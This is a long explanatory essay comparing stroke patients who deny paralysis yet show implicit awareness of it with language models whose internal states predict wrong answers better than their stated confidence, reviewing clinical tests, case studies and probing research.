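# Implicit knowledge of deficits despite explicit denial, in stroke patients and in language models

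## Denial of paralysis, and what counts as implicit knowledge

People with anosognosia for hemiplegia are paralyzed on one side of the body but do not acknowledge it. Most have lost the use of the left side after a stroke in the right half of the brain. They say that the left arm works, and some keep saying so after a doctor has shown them that it does not. Yet some patients act, hesitate or react as if part of them had registered the paralysis.

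*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes one such patient, a 63-year-old man whose left arm and leg were completely paralysed five weeks after a brain haemorrhage. He complained of nothing, yet could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out the right one. Asked whether he could move the left hand, he took hold of it with the right and shook it vigorously. Perhaps he was making up for an arm that he had in some way registered as useless, or perhaps he saw the hand moving and took that as proof that it worked.

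Researchers can often predict from the numbers inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that its answer is wrong, even when the model expresses high confidence in it. Whether this has much in common with patients' denial of paralysis depends on what it takes for a person or a program to know something while saying otherwise.

Joseph Babinski, a neurologist, coined "anosognosia" in 1914, from Greek words for "without", "illness" and "knowledge", to describe unawareness of hemiplegia, the paralysis. Neurologists have since applied the term to unawareness of many other deficits, including blindness and memory loss, but used alone it still means unawareness of hemiplegia. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, treat it as a failure of belief, distinct from a failure of experience. A patient with no feeling in the arm may not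 notice that it stayed still, yet accept from other evidence that it is paralysed. Another may vividly feel the arm fail to move each time, yet never form a lasting belief about it.

Neglect is a different disorder that often accompanies anosognosia. A patient with neglect fails to attend to one side of space or of the body, and may shave only half of his face. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes a simple way to tell the two apart. The examiner brings the paralysed hand to the patient's good side and makes the patient attend to it. Someone with neglect alone will find the hand and may well admit that it does not move, while someone with anosognosia will go on denying the paralysis. Some patients have neglect without anosognosia, and others have anosognosia without neglect. Neuropsychologists speak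 of a dissociation when two measures that usually agree differ, and of a double dissociation when they differ in one direction in some patients and in the opposite direction in others.

### How examiners score denial

The oldest of the standard scales comes from Bisiach and colleagues (1986). The examiner starts with a general question about the patient's complaints, moves on to the strength of the limbs, and finally demonstrates the paralysis, for instance by raising the arm and letting it drop. The score records how far the examiner had to go:

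- 0: the patient mentions the paralysis in answer to the general question.
- 1: the patient mentions it only when asked about the limbs.
- 2: the patient admits it only after the demonstration.
- 3: the patient never admits it.

The man who shook his own hand scored 3.

It is doubtful that a score of 1 indicates anosognosia. Baier and Karnath (2005), whose results Aimola Davies and colleagues discuss, studied 17 stroke patients with that score. Sixteen had answered the general question by naming another symptom of the stroke, but acknowledged their weakness as soon as the examiner asked about it. They were probably just thinking about the other symptom. Many studies therefore count only scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia.

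Berti and colleagues (1996) added a test that asks patients about a movement they have just failed to make. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes a version in which the examiner says "Please touch my hand with your left hand", then asks whether the patient has done it. A patient who acknowledges the paralysis scores 0. One who denies the paralysis but admits that the hand did not reach the examiner's scores 1, and one who denies both the paralysis and the failure scores 2. On this scale, a score of 1 does count as anosognosia. Oddly, a patient with that score correctly reports the failure but does not infer paralysis from it.

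Both interviews depend on speech. The VATAm (Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment) uses drawings of everyday actions instead, and the patient rates the difficulty of each from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe problem). A caregiver rates the patient on the same actions, and the gap between the two ratings measures denial. The arm section has eight items, so the gap can reach 24 points. If a patient rates six actions 0, the caregiver rates those six 3, and the two agree on the rest, the gap is 18, which counts as severe. The threshold for mild anosognosia is 3.3 points in *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage* and 3.8 in the review by Beccherle and colleagues, a difference that matters only for borderline patients. The test also includes impossible actions, to catch people who give implausible answers.

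All three instruments measure explicit awareness, which is what patients convey about the deficit when asked. None can show whether a patient who denies the paralysis is sensitive to it in some other way.

### How common denial is, and how long it lasts

Beccherle and colleagues put the reported prevalence after right-hemisphere damage at 15% to 54%, depending on the method. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, cite a wider range of 13% to 58%, which falls to 10% to 32% when researchers leave out patients with a Bisiach score of 1.

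A single group of patients can produce much of this spread. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, examined 50 people about three days after a right-hemisphere stroke that had weakened or paralysed the left arm. Half scored 0 on the Bisiach scale, 18% scored 1, 14% scored 2 and 18% scored 3. The rate of anosognosia was therefore 32% if a score of 1 does not count and 50% if it does. Patients also rated how well they would manage tasks such as combing their hair with the left hand or opening a bottle before they tried them, and 69% rated themselves higher than the clinician thought realistic. Overrating one's ability to open a bottle is much milder than denying a paralysis, but a study that used such overrating as its criterion would report a prevalence of 69% rather than 32% or 50%.

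The choice of test matters even more after damage to the left half of the brain, which often impairs language. Simioni and colleagues describe a study by Cocchini and colleagues (2009) of 42 patients with such damage. Only 20 could be assessed by spoken interview, which identified two (10%) as anosognosic. The VATAm could be used with 30 and identified 12 (40%). Anosognosia after left-sided strokes must therefore appear rare partly because it is tested by conversation.

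Timing is the other large influence. In the study by Vocat and colleagues, the rate fell from 32% at three days to 18% at about a week and 5% at six months. The 5% is one patient out of 19, and only 14 people took part in all three rounds, so exactly how fast the rate falls is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it does fall. Antoniello and Gottesman, in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, re-examined 22 patients within a week of first finding them anosognosic, and 15 now acknowledged the paralysis.

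Denial can also lift briefly. Holé and colleagues ran cold water into the left ear of three anosognosic patients for 30 seconds, which stimulates the balance organs. Immediately afterwards all three, including the man who had shaken his hand, acknowledged their deficits and scored 0. There was no placebo condition and the examiners knew who had received the treatment, but a change from 3 to 0 is hard to attribute to lenient scoring alone. Even without treatment, patients may answer correctly and then deny everything moments later, and over repeated interviews they can learn what the doctor wants to hear. Any test for hidden knowledge therefore has to score denial in the same session, because a patient who denied the paralysis earlier may be ready to admit it by the time of the test.

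### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents each token in the text so far as a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these lists one layer at a time. The lists are the model's internal states. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. What the individual numbers stand for develops during training and is not chosen by engineers.

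A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers. They give the model many questions with known answers, save its internal states as it responds, mark each response right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the mark. If the probe beats chance on questions left out of its training, the internal states carry information that correlates with whether the model's response is right. The probe is separate from the model, which has no access to the probe's output.

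Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence without a probe in two ways. Stated confidence is the level of confidence the model gives, in words or as a number, when someone asks for it. Probability-based confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, researchers may multiply the probabilities of the tokens, so that three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. That figure partly reflects the wording, because a model can put most of its probability on one fact but divide it between two ways of phrasing that fact.

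To compare such scores, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and its two wrong ones have 70 and 30. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in all of them except 60 against 70, so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 0.83. A perfect AUROC is 1, and chance is 0.5. A tied pair counts as half, so a model that states 95% confidence every time gets 0.5.

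The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model had given its right answers scores of 99, 98 and 96 and its wrong ones 97 and 95, the AUROC would still be 0.83, although the model would have said it was nearly certain of two wrong answers. So a model can be badly overconfident even when its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

### Contained, used and reportable information

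In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophical paper on agents that hold beliefs they judge unjustified, Agolli (2026) distinguishes three relations a system can have to information about its own errors. The system may contain the information, may use it in its behaviour, and may be able to draw on it in its self-assessment. Agolli writes about AI agents that keep or abandon conclusions, but the distinctions also apply to patients if "use" covers any action and "self-assessment" covers what patients report about themselves.

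A system contains information if somebody who examined its internal states could in principle recover it. A neurologist with a scan of the 63-year-old man's brain could see where the bleeding had damaged the pathways for movement, and infer that his left side was weak. His brain therefore contained the information that he was paralysed, but nobody would say that he knew it for that reason. A probe result, on its own, shows only that a model contains information in this sense. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which a probe on one model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.74. The internal states evidently held more information about whether the answers were right than the model reported, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model used it.

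A system uses information when that information shapes what it does. Antoniello and Gottesman looked for this at the bedside by asking patients to grab the examiner's hand with their left hand. Some patients who denied any weakness reached across with the right hand, picked up the limp left one and carried it towards the examiner. They count this as a sign of implicit knowledge, because the strategy makes sense only if the left arm cannot do the job. For models, Agolli points to an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2025), who gave models contrary advice after they had answered a question. Probability-based confidence in the original answer predicted whether a model would switch. Models switched easily when confidence was below a certain level and abruptly stopped switching above it. This doesn't prove that the confidence signal caused the behaviour, but it does link the two. Abstention,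 in which a model declines to answer or passes the question on, could also depend on such a signal.

Information is reportable if self-report can draw on it. Another of Holé and colleagues' patients, a 69-year-old woman, did not mention her arm until the doctor pressed her. She then said that it did not move well, and added that she was not left-handed anyway. She was playing the problem down, but she could report it. Lindsey (2025), as Agolli relates, ran a corresponding test on models by injecting representations of known concepts into their internal states and asking them about those states. The most capable models succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions. On the other trials, the concept was present because the experimenter had put it there, but the model did not report it. Those trials were failures of readout, the step by which information in the internal states comes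 to shape the model's words.

To count as implicit knowledge, information must affect what the patient or the model does, not just be present, while the patient or model reports as if it were absent. In patients this is usually called implicit awareness, which means sensitivity to the deficit that shows in action, reaction time, emotion or bodily response during denial. In emergent awareness, by contrast, the patient does acknowledge the deficit in words, but only on trying to act. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients*, give the example of someone who claims to be able to drive and takes it back on trying to. Agolli's argument that an agent can sometimes do well to keep a belief its self-assessment rejects also requires the information to be used, not just present.

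It is hard to show that a patient or model uses implicit knowledge. Vocat and colleagues mention patients who deny their paralysis yet stay in bed, perhaps because they have some knowledge of it, or perhaps just because a nurse told them to. A convincing task is one that patients would approach differently if they really believed their arm worked, such as lifting a heavy object that normally takes two hands. For a model, the equivalent is to alter the internal signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

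## Bedside observations of patients who deny paralysis

Watching these patients on the ward first suggested that they know more than they say. In *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018) quote Bisiach and Geminiani's 1991 remark that patients who deny their paralysis "usually do not object of being confined to bed". Bisiach and Geminiani also described deniers who avoided two-handed activities, and patients who admitted the paralysis but then tried to get up and walk.

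Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, take this to mean that awareness can fail in speech and in behaviour independently. The patients who admit the paralysis but still try to walk are essential to that argument. They do not fit the alternative explanation that talking about a deficit is harder than acting sensibly around it, so that patients with a little awareness manage only the easier task.

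However, these observations are weak evidence about any one patient. Patients who stay in bed may simply be doing as they are told, and some patients are apathetic and may avoid two-handed activities because they start few activities of any kind. Those who try to walk may be acting out of lifelong habit, or may have learned from the staff to say they are paralyzed without believing it. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, mention a patient who eventually admitted the paralysis under questioning but did not appear to believe it.

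Confusion is unlikely to explain this kind of self-contradiction in the patient whom House and Hodges described in 1988 in *Persistent denial of handicap after infarction of the right basal ganglia*. The stroke had damaged only structures beneath the cortex, and the patient kept denying the handicap despite having no dementia and no visual or sensory neglect. So denial can persist without general intellectual decline. House and Hodges also noticed that the answers depended on whose abilities the question was about. Other researchers later examined this effect in a much larger group.

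### Asking about the examiner instead of the patient

Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, assessed 64 hemiplegic stroke patients and a control group. They asked patients to rate how well they could do tasks such as tying a knot "in your present state" compared with their normal ability, from nought (not at all) to ten (as well as usual). They then asked how well the examiner could do the same tasks, compared with the examiner's usual ability, if the examiner were in the patient's present state.

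Some patients overrated their own abilities but not those of the examiner, when asked how the examiner would do in the same condition. In the most extreme case, a patient would rate their own ability to tie a knot at 10 and the examiner's at 0. The question does not say what the condition is, so a patient who answers it correctly must have some information about it. Marcel and colleagues call this split awareness of a single aspect of the paralysis.

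This is probably the best of the bedside methods. Both questions contain the words "your present state", so both give the patient the same hint that something is wrong. Random fluctuation is also an unlikely explanation, because it should push the answers in either direction, and patients with right-hemisphere damage tended to be more optimistic about themselves than about the examiner.

It still isn't clear that the patients were drawing on knowledge of the arm. They could have thought the question was about what kind of patient the doctor took them to be, which any hospital patient could guess. Pride may also have influenced their answers. In the same study, men were more likely than women to overrate their ability to drive, which is easier to explain by what driving means to men than by any difference in what the patients knew about their arms.

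General skill at taking other people's point of view is a less likely explanation. Beccherle and colleagues describe later experiments in which anosognosic patients could work out what another person would see but had trouble inferring what that person would think, especially about paralysis. If that is typical, the third-person question should give many patients little help, which makes it more striking when a patient does change their answer.

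Marcel and colleagues also asked patients to explain how they would manage the tasks they had overrated. Some gave explanations that would make sense from a person with two good hands, but others gave bizarre ones. One patient talked of using a robot, and another said that the arm had a cold. Marcel and colleagues think the bizarre explanations imply some awareness, since a person with two working hands wouldn't need a robot to tie a knot. That seems reasonable, but the awareness could be very recent. A patient who has just failed at something and has to account for it can first notice the problem at that moment.

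### The mock injection

Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) gave a patient who denied being paralysed an excuse for not moving the left arm. According to Beccherle and colleagues, the doctor told the patient that an injection would anaesthetise the arm and paralyse it for a few minutes, but the syringe contained only saline. Afterwards the patient reported that the left arm was not moving and "seemed to want to do nothing". The same procedure on the right arm did not lead the patient to report paralysis.

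The right arm served as a control, because a patient who only repeated what the doctor said should have reported that it was paralysed too. But the right arm still moved, which gave the patient plain evidence against the doctor's suggestion, while the left arm stayed still, as the doctor had suggested it would. A suggestible patient with no earlier knowledge of the paralysis could therefore have given the same answers.

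A better control would have been to inject the left arm and say that the injection would do nothing. If the patient had also admitted the paralysis after that injection, the cause would have to be the needle, the extra attention to the arm, or a spontaneous change of answer, which is common in this disorder.

Confusion is a less likely explanation here. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body*, a report on the same research, describes three women aged 77 and 78 who, according to Ramachandran, were lucid, conversed fluently and could do simple arithmetic. The injection suggests that the patient could perceive and report that the arm was still once there was a harmless reason for it. It is much weaker evidence that the patient had known this an hour earlier.

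### Cold water in the ear

Evidence about that earlier period comes from caloric stimulation, the cold-water treatment that Holé and colleagues used. When the stimulation works, the patient's eyes begin to flick from side to side as if the head were turning. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes a patient of Bisiach's, a woman in her eighties who insisted that her left arm belonged to her mother. After receiving cold water in her left ear, she said that the arm was her own. Bisiach repeated this several times, and each time the effect wore off, after anywhere from 15 seconds to two hours, and she again said that the arm was her mother's. Her delusion was about who owned the arm, not whether it could move, but the case gave Ramachandran the idea of trying the treatment on a patient who denied her paralysis.

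Mrs M., a 76-year-old Californian, had had a stroke several days before Ramachandran saw her. She knew that she was in hospital and that it was Tuesday. She said she could use both hands. When Ramachandran asked her to point at a student with her left hand, it didn't move, and she told him she hadn't wanted to point. A few minutes later she said that the hand in her lap was her son's.

Ramachandran and two colleagues then put cold water in her left ear and waited for the eye movements. She now said that the arm was hers and was paralysed. When asked how long it had been paralysed, she correctly said several days. When the effect wore off some hours later, she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it.

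Ramachandran was impressed by Mrs M.'s answer about how long her arm had been paralysed. If the water had only allowed her to perceive the arm properly, she would have known that it was paralysed now, but not since when. He concluded that her brain had been recording the paralysis while she denied it, and that she could not access the record until the water took effect. In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), he calls it a "repressed" memory that came to the surface.

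A simpler explanation is that Mrs M. worked out how long her arm had been paralysed once she could see that it was. She knew that her daughter had brought her to hospital, and may well have known roughly when, so she could have inferred that the paralysis began when she fell ill. The question presupposed that the paralysis had lasted for some time, but not how long.

One detail in Shreeve's account favours this explanation. While Mrs M. was admitting the paralysis, she showed no knowledge of ever having denied it. If the water had restored her memory of the past few days, she should have remembered telling several people that her arm was fine. Perhaps she recovered only the memory of the paralysis, but her failure to remember the denials is easier to explain if she worked out her answers on the spot. Ramachandran could have tested this by asking about something she could not have worked out,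 such as what had happened when he asked her to point at the student.

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a theory by Berti and colleagues that also doesn't assume a stored record of the paralysis. On this theory, the brain normally compares the intended movement with the actual one, and patients with anosognosia can no longer detect a mismatch. Cold water may temporarily and strongly activate the damaged areas, so that their surviving parts can make the comparison again. If so, Mrs M. would have been discovering her paralysis rather than remembering it.

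Patients can make this kind of discovery without cold water. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe NS, a 27-year-old man who was still denying his paralysis more than a year after a severe head injury. When asked to lift the arm, he tried hard, failed, and said "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but the insight did not last. His surprise makes it hard to believe that he had known all along, although he may differ from Mrs M. in this.

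### How much of this could be chance or selection

Patients' answers change from one moment to the next even without treatment, so an admission that follows an intervention may not have been caused by it. This is a serious problem for the mock injection evidence, which comes from one patient. It is less serious for cold water, because Bisiach's patient changed her answer repeatedly and relapsed each time, and because Holé and colleagues saw denial lift in every patient they treated for it. Oddly, Mrs M. went on admitting her paralysis for hours, although Holé and colleagues put the effect at about 15 minutes. Ordinary fluctuation may account for some of that time.

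Cold water in the ear is also unpleasant, and might just wake people up. Beccherle and colleagues note that patients in the first days after a stroke are often sleepy or disoriented and sometimes make things up, so better alertness alone could improve their answers. Holé and colleagues found some evidence against this when they asked eight patients with neglect to imagine a map of France and name the towns they could "see". After the cold water, the median number of towns named on the left half of the map rose from 0.5 to 7, but the total number did not change significantly. If the patients had only become more alert, they should have named more towns on both halves of the map. This result applies to denial only if the water affects neglect and denial in the same way.

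The lack of a placebo condition, such as water in the other ear, matters because examining a patient can change the patient's answer. Adair and colleagues (1997), whose work Jenkinson and Fotopoulou discuss, used a barbiturate to produce temporary paralysis and denial in four people awaiting epilepsy surgery. Three of them became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move the arm. If a doctor pours in the water and then repeats the whole examination, either step might lift the denial.

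Publication also favours striking cases, so a patient who denies the paralysis both before and after the water is less likely to be reported. Striking remarks are favoured in the same way. After failing to tie a shoelace, another of Ramachandran's patients, Mrs R., told a student that she had done it "with both hands". Ramachandran took this as a sign of tacit knowledge, because people with two good hands have no reason to mention them. But she had just been taking part in an experiment about one-handed and two-handed tasks, which may have prompted the remark, and a researcher who talks to patients for hours will hear some remarks that sound revealing.

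The series by Holé and colleagues is less open to this objection, because they had recruited their patients for the map study and examined every one who turned out to be anosognosic. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* (Ronchi and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient with left-hemisphere damage whose denial of right-sided paralysis also lifted. The patient was ambidextrous, so may not have had the usual division of functions between the hemispheres.

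There is little doubt that some patients deny a paralysis when answering one question and take account of it when answering another, or that denial can lift within minutes. One careful case is enough to show that such things happen. Case reports can't show how often they happen, because nobody has counted the patients in whom doctors looked for such signs and found none. They also can't show whether a patient who acknowledges the paralysis is remembering it or has just discovered it, as long as the patient would say the same thing either way.

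Ramachandran drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* he also reports that patients given a choice between a one-handed and a two-handed task nearly always picked the two-handed one, and he infers that they had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis. Mrs M. was one of the patients who chose this way. If her brain did hold a record of the paralysis, she evidently did not use it when she chose.

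## What patients do when a task needs two hands

In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome*, Ramachandran gave patients who denied their paralysis a choice between a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, and a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks. The two-handed task carried a larger prize, but patients with some inkling of their paralysis should have settled for the one-handed task. They chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. They failed at it repeatedly, but showed no frustration and kept choosing it.

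The result is good evidence that the denial was sincere, because insincere patients would have been giving up money. It is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the patients had no tacit knowledge. People choose between prizes by thinking about what they can do, so a patient who says "I can tie a shoelace" will naturally pick the shoelace. If some knowledge of the paralysis affects only how patients move, this test would miss it. The failure to learn is harder to reconcile with tacit knowledge, although a patient who believes the lace is tied sees no failure to learn from.

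In *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) gave 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage the VATAm, in which patients rate their own abilities, and a series of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. They scored how patients approached each task, regardless of what the patients said about it. Most of those who denied their impairment approached the tasks as if both hands worked, which agrees with Ramachandran. But a minority used a one-handed approach from the start despite denying their impairment, and the disagreement with Ramachandran is only about these patients.

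### Where the hand takes hold

The most detailed evidence on that minority comes from Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*. They compared 12 deniers with 12 equally paralysed patients who knew they were paralysed. The examiner showed each denier five objects: a saucepan, a basin, a tea tray with six glasses, an umbrella, and a wooden rod 130 cm long. For each, the examiner asked how many hands the patient would use to pick it up and hold it level. If the patient said two, the examiner demonstrated the lift with both hands and then asked the patient to do it.

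People lifting a tray with both hands put the right hand at the right end, but those with only one usable hand have to hold the tray near the middle to keep it from tipping. Moro and colleagues measured the distance from the right end to the thumb as a percentage of the object's length, so a grip at the middle scored 50%. Patients lifted each of five objects four times, and an average above 25% across all five counted as implicit awareness.

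All 12 deniers said that they would use two hands, but five of them averaged more than 25%. Two others, NC and AG, grasped the extreme right end every time, as they would if the left hand were about to take the other end. The remaining five grasped the rod, the umbrella or both closer to the middle, but grasped the other objects at or near the right end.

In this design, the claim and the action concern the same object and occur moments apart, so a difference in difficulty between two separate tests is less likely to explain the conflict.

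Neglect is the obvious alternative explanation for gripping the right end. A patient who doesn't attend to the left half of a tray may take hold of what seems to be the middle. Moro and colleagues guarded against this by placing the objects on the right for patients with neglect. They also gave the task to five patients who had neglect but knew that they were paralysed, and all five gripped near the middle, with averages from 43% to 50%. Among the deniers, AG crossed out 38 of 40 lines on a standard test of neglect, which is nearly perfect, but still gripped the very end of every object. CF crossed out only six, but was one of the five deniers who shifted towards the middle. So neglect probably doesn't explain the difference between these patients.

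The length of the objects is a more serious problem. Moro and colleagues suggest that the umbrella and the rod drew some patients' attention to the left, and their hand followed. Leverage may have mattered too. If the weight is evenly spread, the rod held by the end twists the wrist about 4.5 times as strongly as the saucepan does. A patient could have moved towards the middle because the rod was obviously unmanageable from the end, without registering anything about the left arm.

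The number of patients who showed implicit awareness also depends on the cut-off. The 25% cut-off is just the point halfway between the end and the middle, and four of the five patients who passed it averaged between 25% and 29%. Only one patient would have passed a cut-off of 30%, while eight would have passed a cut-off of 15%. CB, the patient nearest the 25% cut-off, exceeded it on only two of the five objects. The difference between CB and the deniers below the cut-off also fell just short of significance (p = 0.067), even though those deniers were selected for their low scores, which makes a difference easier to find.

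Without the two long objects, the five patients averaged between 18% and 42% on the saucepan, basin and tray, while the other seven averaged between 0% and 6%. This wide gap does not depend on where one sets the cutoff, so the five did behave differently.

It is less clear that they behaved differently because they knew something about the arm. Most of them still gripped the tray well short of the middle, where patients who know they are paralysed hold it. The published figures are averages over four lifts, so 25% could mean that a patient gripped the tray a quarter of the way along every time, or gripped the end twice and the middle twice. Someone who felt the tray tip and then corrected their grip would be likely to produce the second pattern. That patient would have learned how to hold the tray, without necessarily knowing that the arm was paralysed. The position of the hand on the first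 lift would be much better evidence.

Two of the five are also unusual cases. TD admitted in an interview that his arm and leg were paralysed, and denied only that this affected his everyday activities. His grip may therefore have reflected explicit knowledge rather than implicit awareness. FG, whose average of 40% was by far the most convincing, was the only patient with damage to the left hemisphere and said he had originally been left-handed.

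Habit could also play a part. These patients were in rehabilitation, where people learn to do things with one hand. The five who shifted were tested an average of 97 days after their strokes, while NC and AG, who never shifted, were tested after 22 and 33 days. But SG was tested after 147 days and still took hold of most objects near the right end, so practice alone doesn't guarantee a sensible grip.

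Moro and colleagues also describe a patient, PS, whose statements during the task conflicted with his interview answers. He scored only 1 out of 23 on the interview about his paralysis, where higher scores mean less awareness. Yet he gripped the saucepan, basin and tray by the extreme right end, and he said on every trial that he would use both hands. This looks like the reverse pattern, but because his actions matched what he said at the time, it does not complete a double dissociation between words and actions.

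The brain scans loosely fit the idea that awareness in action has its own basis in the brain. Patients with less implicit awareness tended to have damage in the middle part of the temporal lobe and in the white matter in front of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to control movement. There were few patients, and CT scans show white matter poorly, so this is only a lead for further work.

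### Finding out by trying

Moro and colleagues gave the same 12 deniers a second task to measure emergent awareness. The examiner asked them to tie a knot, close a coffee pot, clap, deal cards and cut paper, and to judge before, during and after each attempt how well they could do the action. On each action, patients scored 3 if they realised there was a problem as soon as the examiner gave the instruction, 2 if they realised during the attempt, 1 if they realised only after failing, and 0 if they never did. The maximum total was 15.

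Three patients met the criterion for emergent awareness: AG with 14 points, NC with 9 and SG with 8. None of them was among the five who had shifted their grip. The most striking case is AG, who gripped every object as if the left hand would take the other end, yet acknowledged the problem before starting four of the five actions.

Across all 12 patients, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of -0.68, so the patients who compensated most in action tended to be the slowest to admit the problem in words. Moro and colleagues infer that the two tasks measure different abilities, which may be right. The correlation could also arise because patients who automatically find a one-handed solution rarely fail and so have little to notice, whereas some of those who try to use both hands notice their conspicuous failures. With only 12 patients, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from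 about -0.2 to -0.9.

The figure of three patients is weak evidence of how aware the group was. The criterion was a score in the top quarter of the group's own scores, so about three of the 12 would have met it at any level of awareness.

In *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017) tested more directly how attempting an action affects denial. Eight deniers and eight patients who knew about their paralysis rated, from 0 to 10, how well they could do 20 actions that were impossible for them. They gave these ratings in an interview and just before, during and after each attempt. The deniers' ratings became more realistic during the attempt and stayed so afterwards, while the other patients' ratings hardly changed. So at least some deniers learn from failure, unlike the patients Ramachandran described. However, the deniers' improvement did not clearly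 extend to questions about other everyday activities, where it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07).

Half of the actions were dangerous, such as walking, cutting one's nails with scissors, or taking a large full pan off the stove. Each had a safer counterpart, such as lifting a tray of glasses instead of the pan. D'Imperio and colleagues expected danger to bring out awareness, and patients did rate the dangerous actions lower. But so did patients who already knew that they were paralysed, which suggests that the lower ratings reflected ordinary caution. The ratings were also spoken, and D'Imperio and colleagues didn't measure whether deniers avoided the dangerous actions while insisting that they could do them, which would have been evidence of implicit knowledge.

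### How many deniers compensate

Five out of 12 is a shaky estimate of how common implicit awareness is. Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, found none in the only two deniers they tested. Six of their tasks could be done with one hand. Two patients who knew about their paralysis gripped a bottle between their legs to open it, put one hand under the middle of a tray, and clapped by hitting the paralysed hand where it lay on the table. The two deniers twisted the top of the bottle as if the other hand were holding it, took the tray by one handle, and clapped with one hand in the air. The two results are compatible, because if five out of 12 were the true rate, a sample of two would contain no compensating patient about a third of the time.

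In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Antoniello and Gottesman studied a larger group in the first days after a stroke and saw signs of implicit knowledge in seven of 29 deniers (24%). They counted it as a sign when a patient used the right hand to fetch the limp left hand or to pull the examiner's hand over to it. The right hand had to cross to the patient's left side, so they did not count patients who moved the right arm in place of the left without noticing, a different error that they also saw.

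These patients are useful for judging the role of habit because they had typically had their strokes only about a day earlier, which left almost no time to learn one-handed routines. Fetching the arm could still be a reaction to a failed movement. A patient who tries to move the left hand and feels nothing happen may reach for it without having known beforehand that it was paralyzed. Whatever these patients knew, they were no more likely than the others to acknowledge the paralysis a week later.

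*The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, by Moro, Besharati and colleagues, has the largest sample. The researchers gave 40 test items to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. After excluding patients with too many missing answers and two who were unsuitable as controls, they analysed 100 patients, of whom 48 denied their paralysis and 52 knew about it. Three practical items asked patients to lift a tray of glasses, open a book at a given page, and put a glove on the left hand. Patients scored 0 if they promptly found a one-handed method, such as gripping the tray in the middle or pulling on the glove with their mouth. They scored 1 if they hesitated, and 2 if they acted as if both hands worked and failed.

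They then ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items on which patients' scores tend to rise and fall together. It produced five groups:

- explicit awareness, measured by what patients said about their movements and daily activities
- implicit awareness, measured by the practical items
- the sense that the limb belongs to oneself
- the sense of controlling the limb, together with illusions that it has moved
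- emotional reactions to the paralysis

Only explicit and implicit awareness helped distinguish the deniers from the other patients, and the scores for the five groups did not correlate with one another. This is probably the best evidence that watching patients act reveals something that questioning them does not.

Although spoken denial and failure on the practical items are separate, they are related. Of the 48 deniers, 34 failed the practical items, compared with 12 of the 52 other patients. A patient who denies the paralysis is therefore much more likely to act as if it didn't exist, as Cocchini and colleagues had found in 2010. But 14 deniers failed only the spoken part, and 11 of the patients diagnosed as aware failed only the practical part.

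Those 11 patients are limited evidence, because the cut-off on the practical items was 0.75 points out of a possible 6, so a single hesitation was enough to fail. People who have recently lost the use of an arm might hesitate over a glove for many reasons. Patients with neglect of their own bodies did worse on these items, as did patients with more severe general cognitive impairment, so some failures may reflect trouble planning an action rather than a lack of knowledge about the arm.

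The cut-off was strict, so the 14 deniers must have dealt with all three items without hesitating, which makes their performance more impressive. The glove is better evidence of implicit knowledge than the book, though. Many people with two good hands would lay a book on the table to open it, but pulling on a glove with one's teeth is much harder to explain if the patient believes the other hand works.

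Random measurement error could also account for some of the 14. Even if the spoken questions and the practical items measured exactly the same awareness, patients near the borderline would sometimes pass one and fail the other, and so appear to show a dissociation. Testing the same patients twice would rule this out if the same ones stood out both times. The separate components make error alone an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

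| Source | Deniers tested | Deniers who compensated | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moro and colleagues (2011) | 12 | 5 | Average grip more than 25% of the way along five objects |
| Garbarini and colleagues | 2 | 0 | A one-handed method in any of six tasks |
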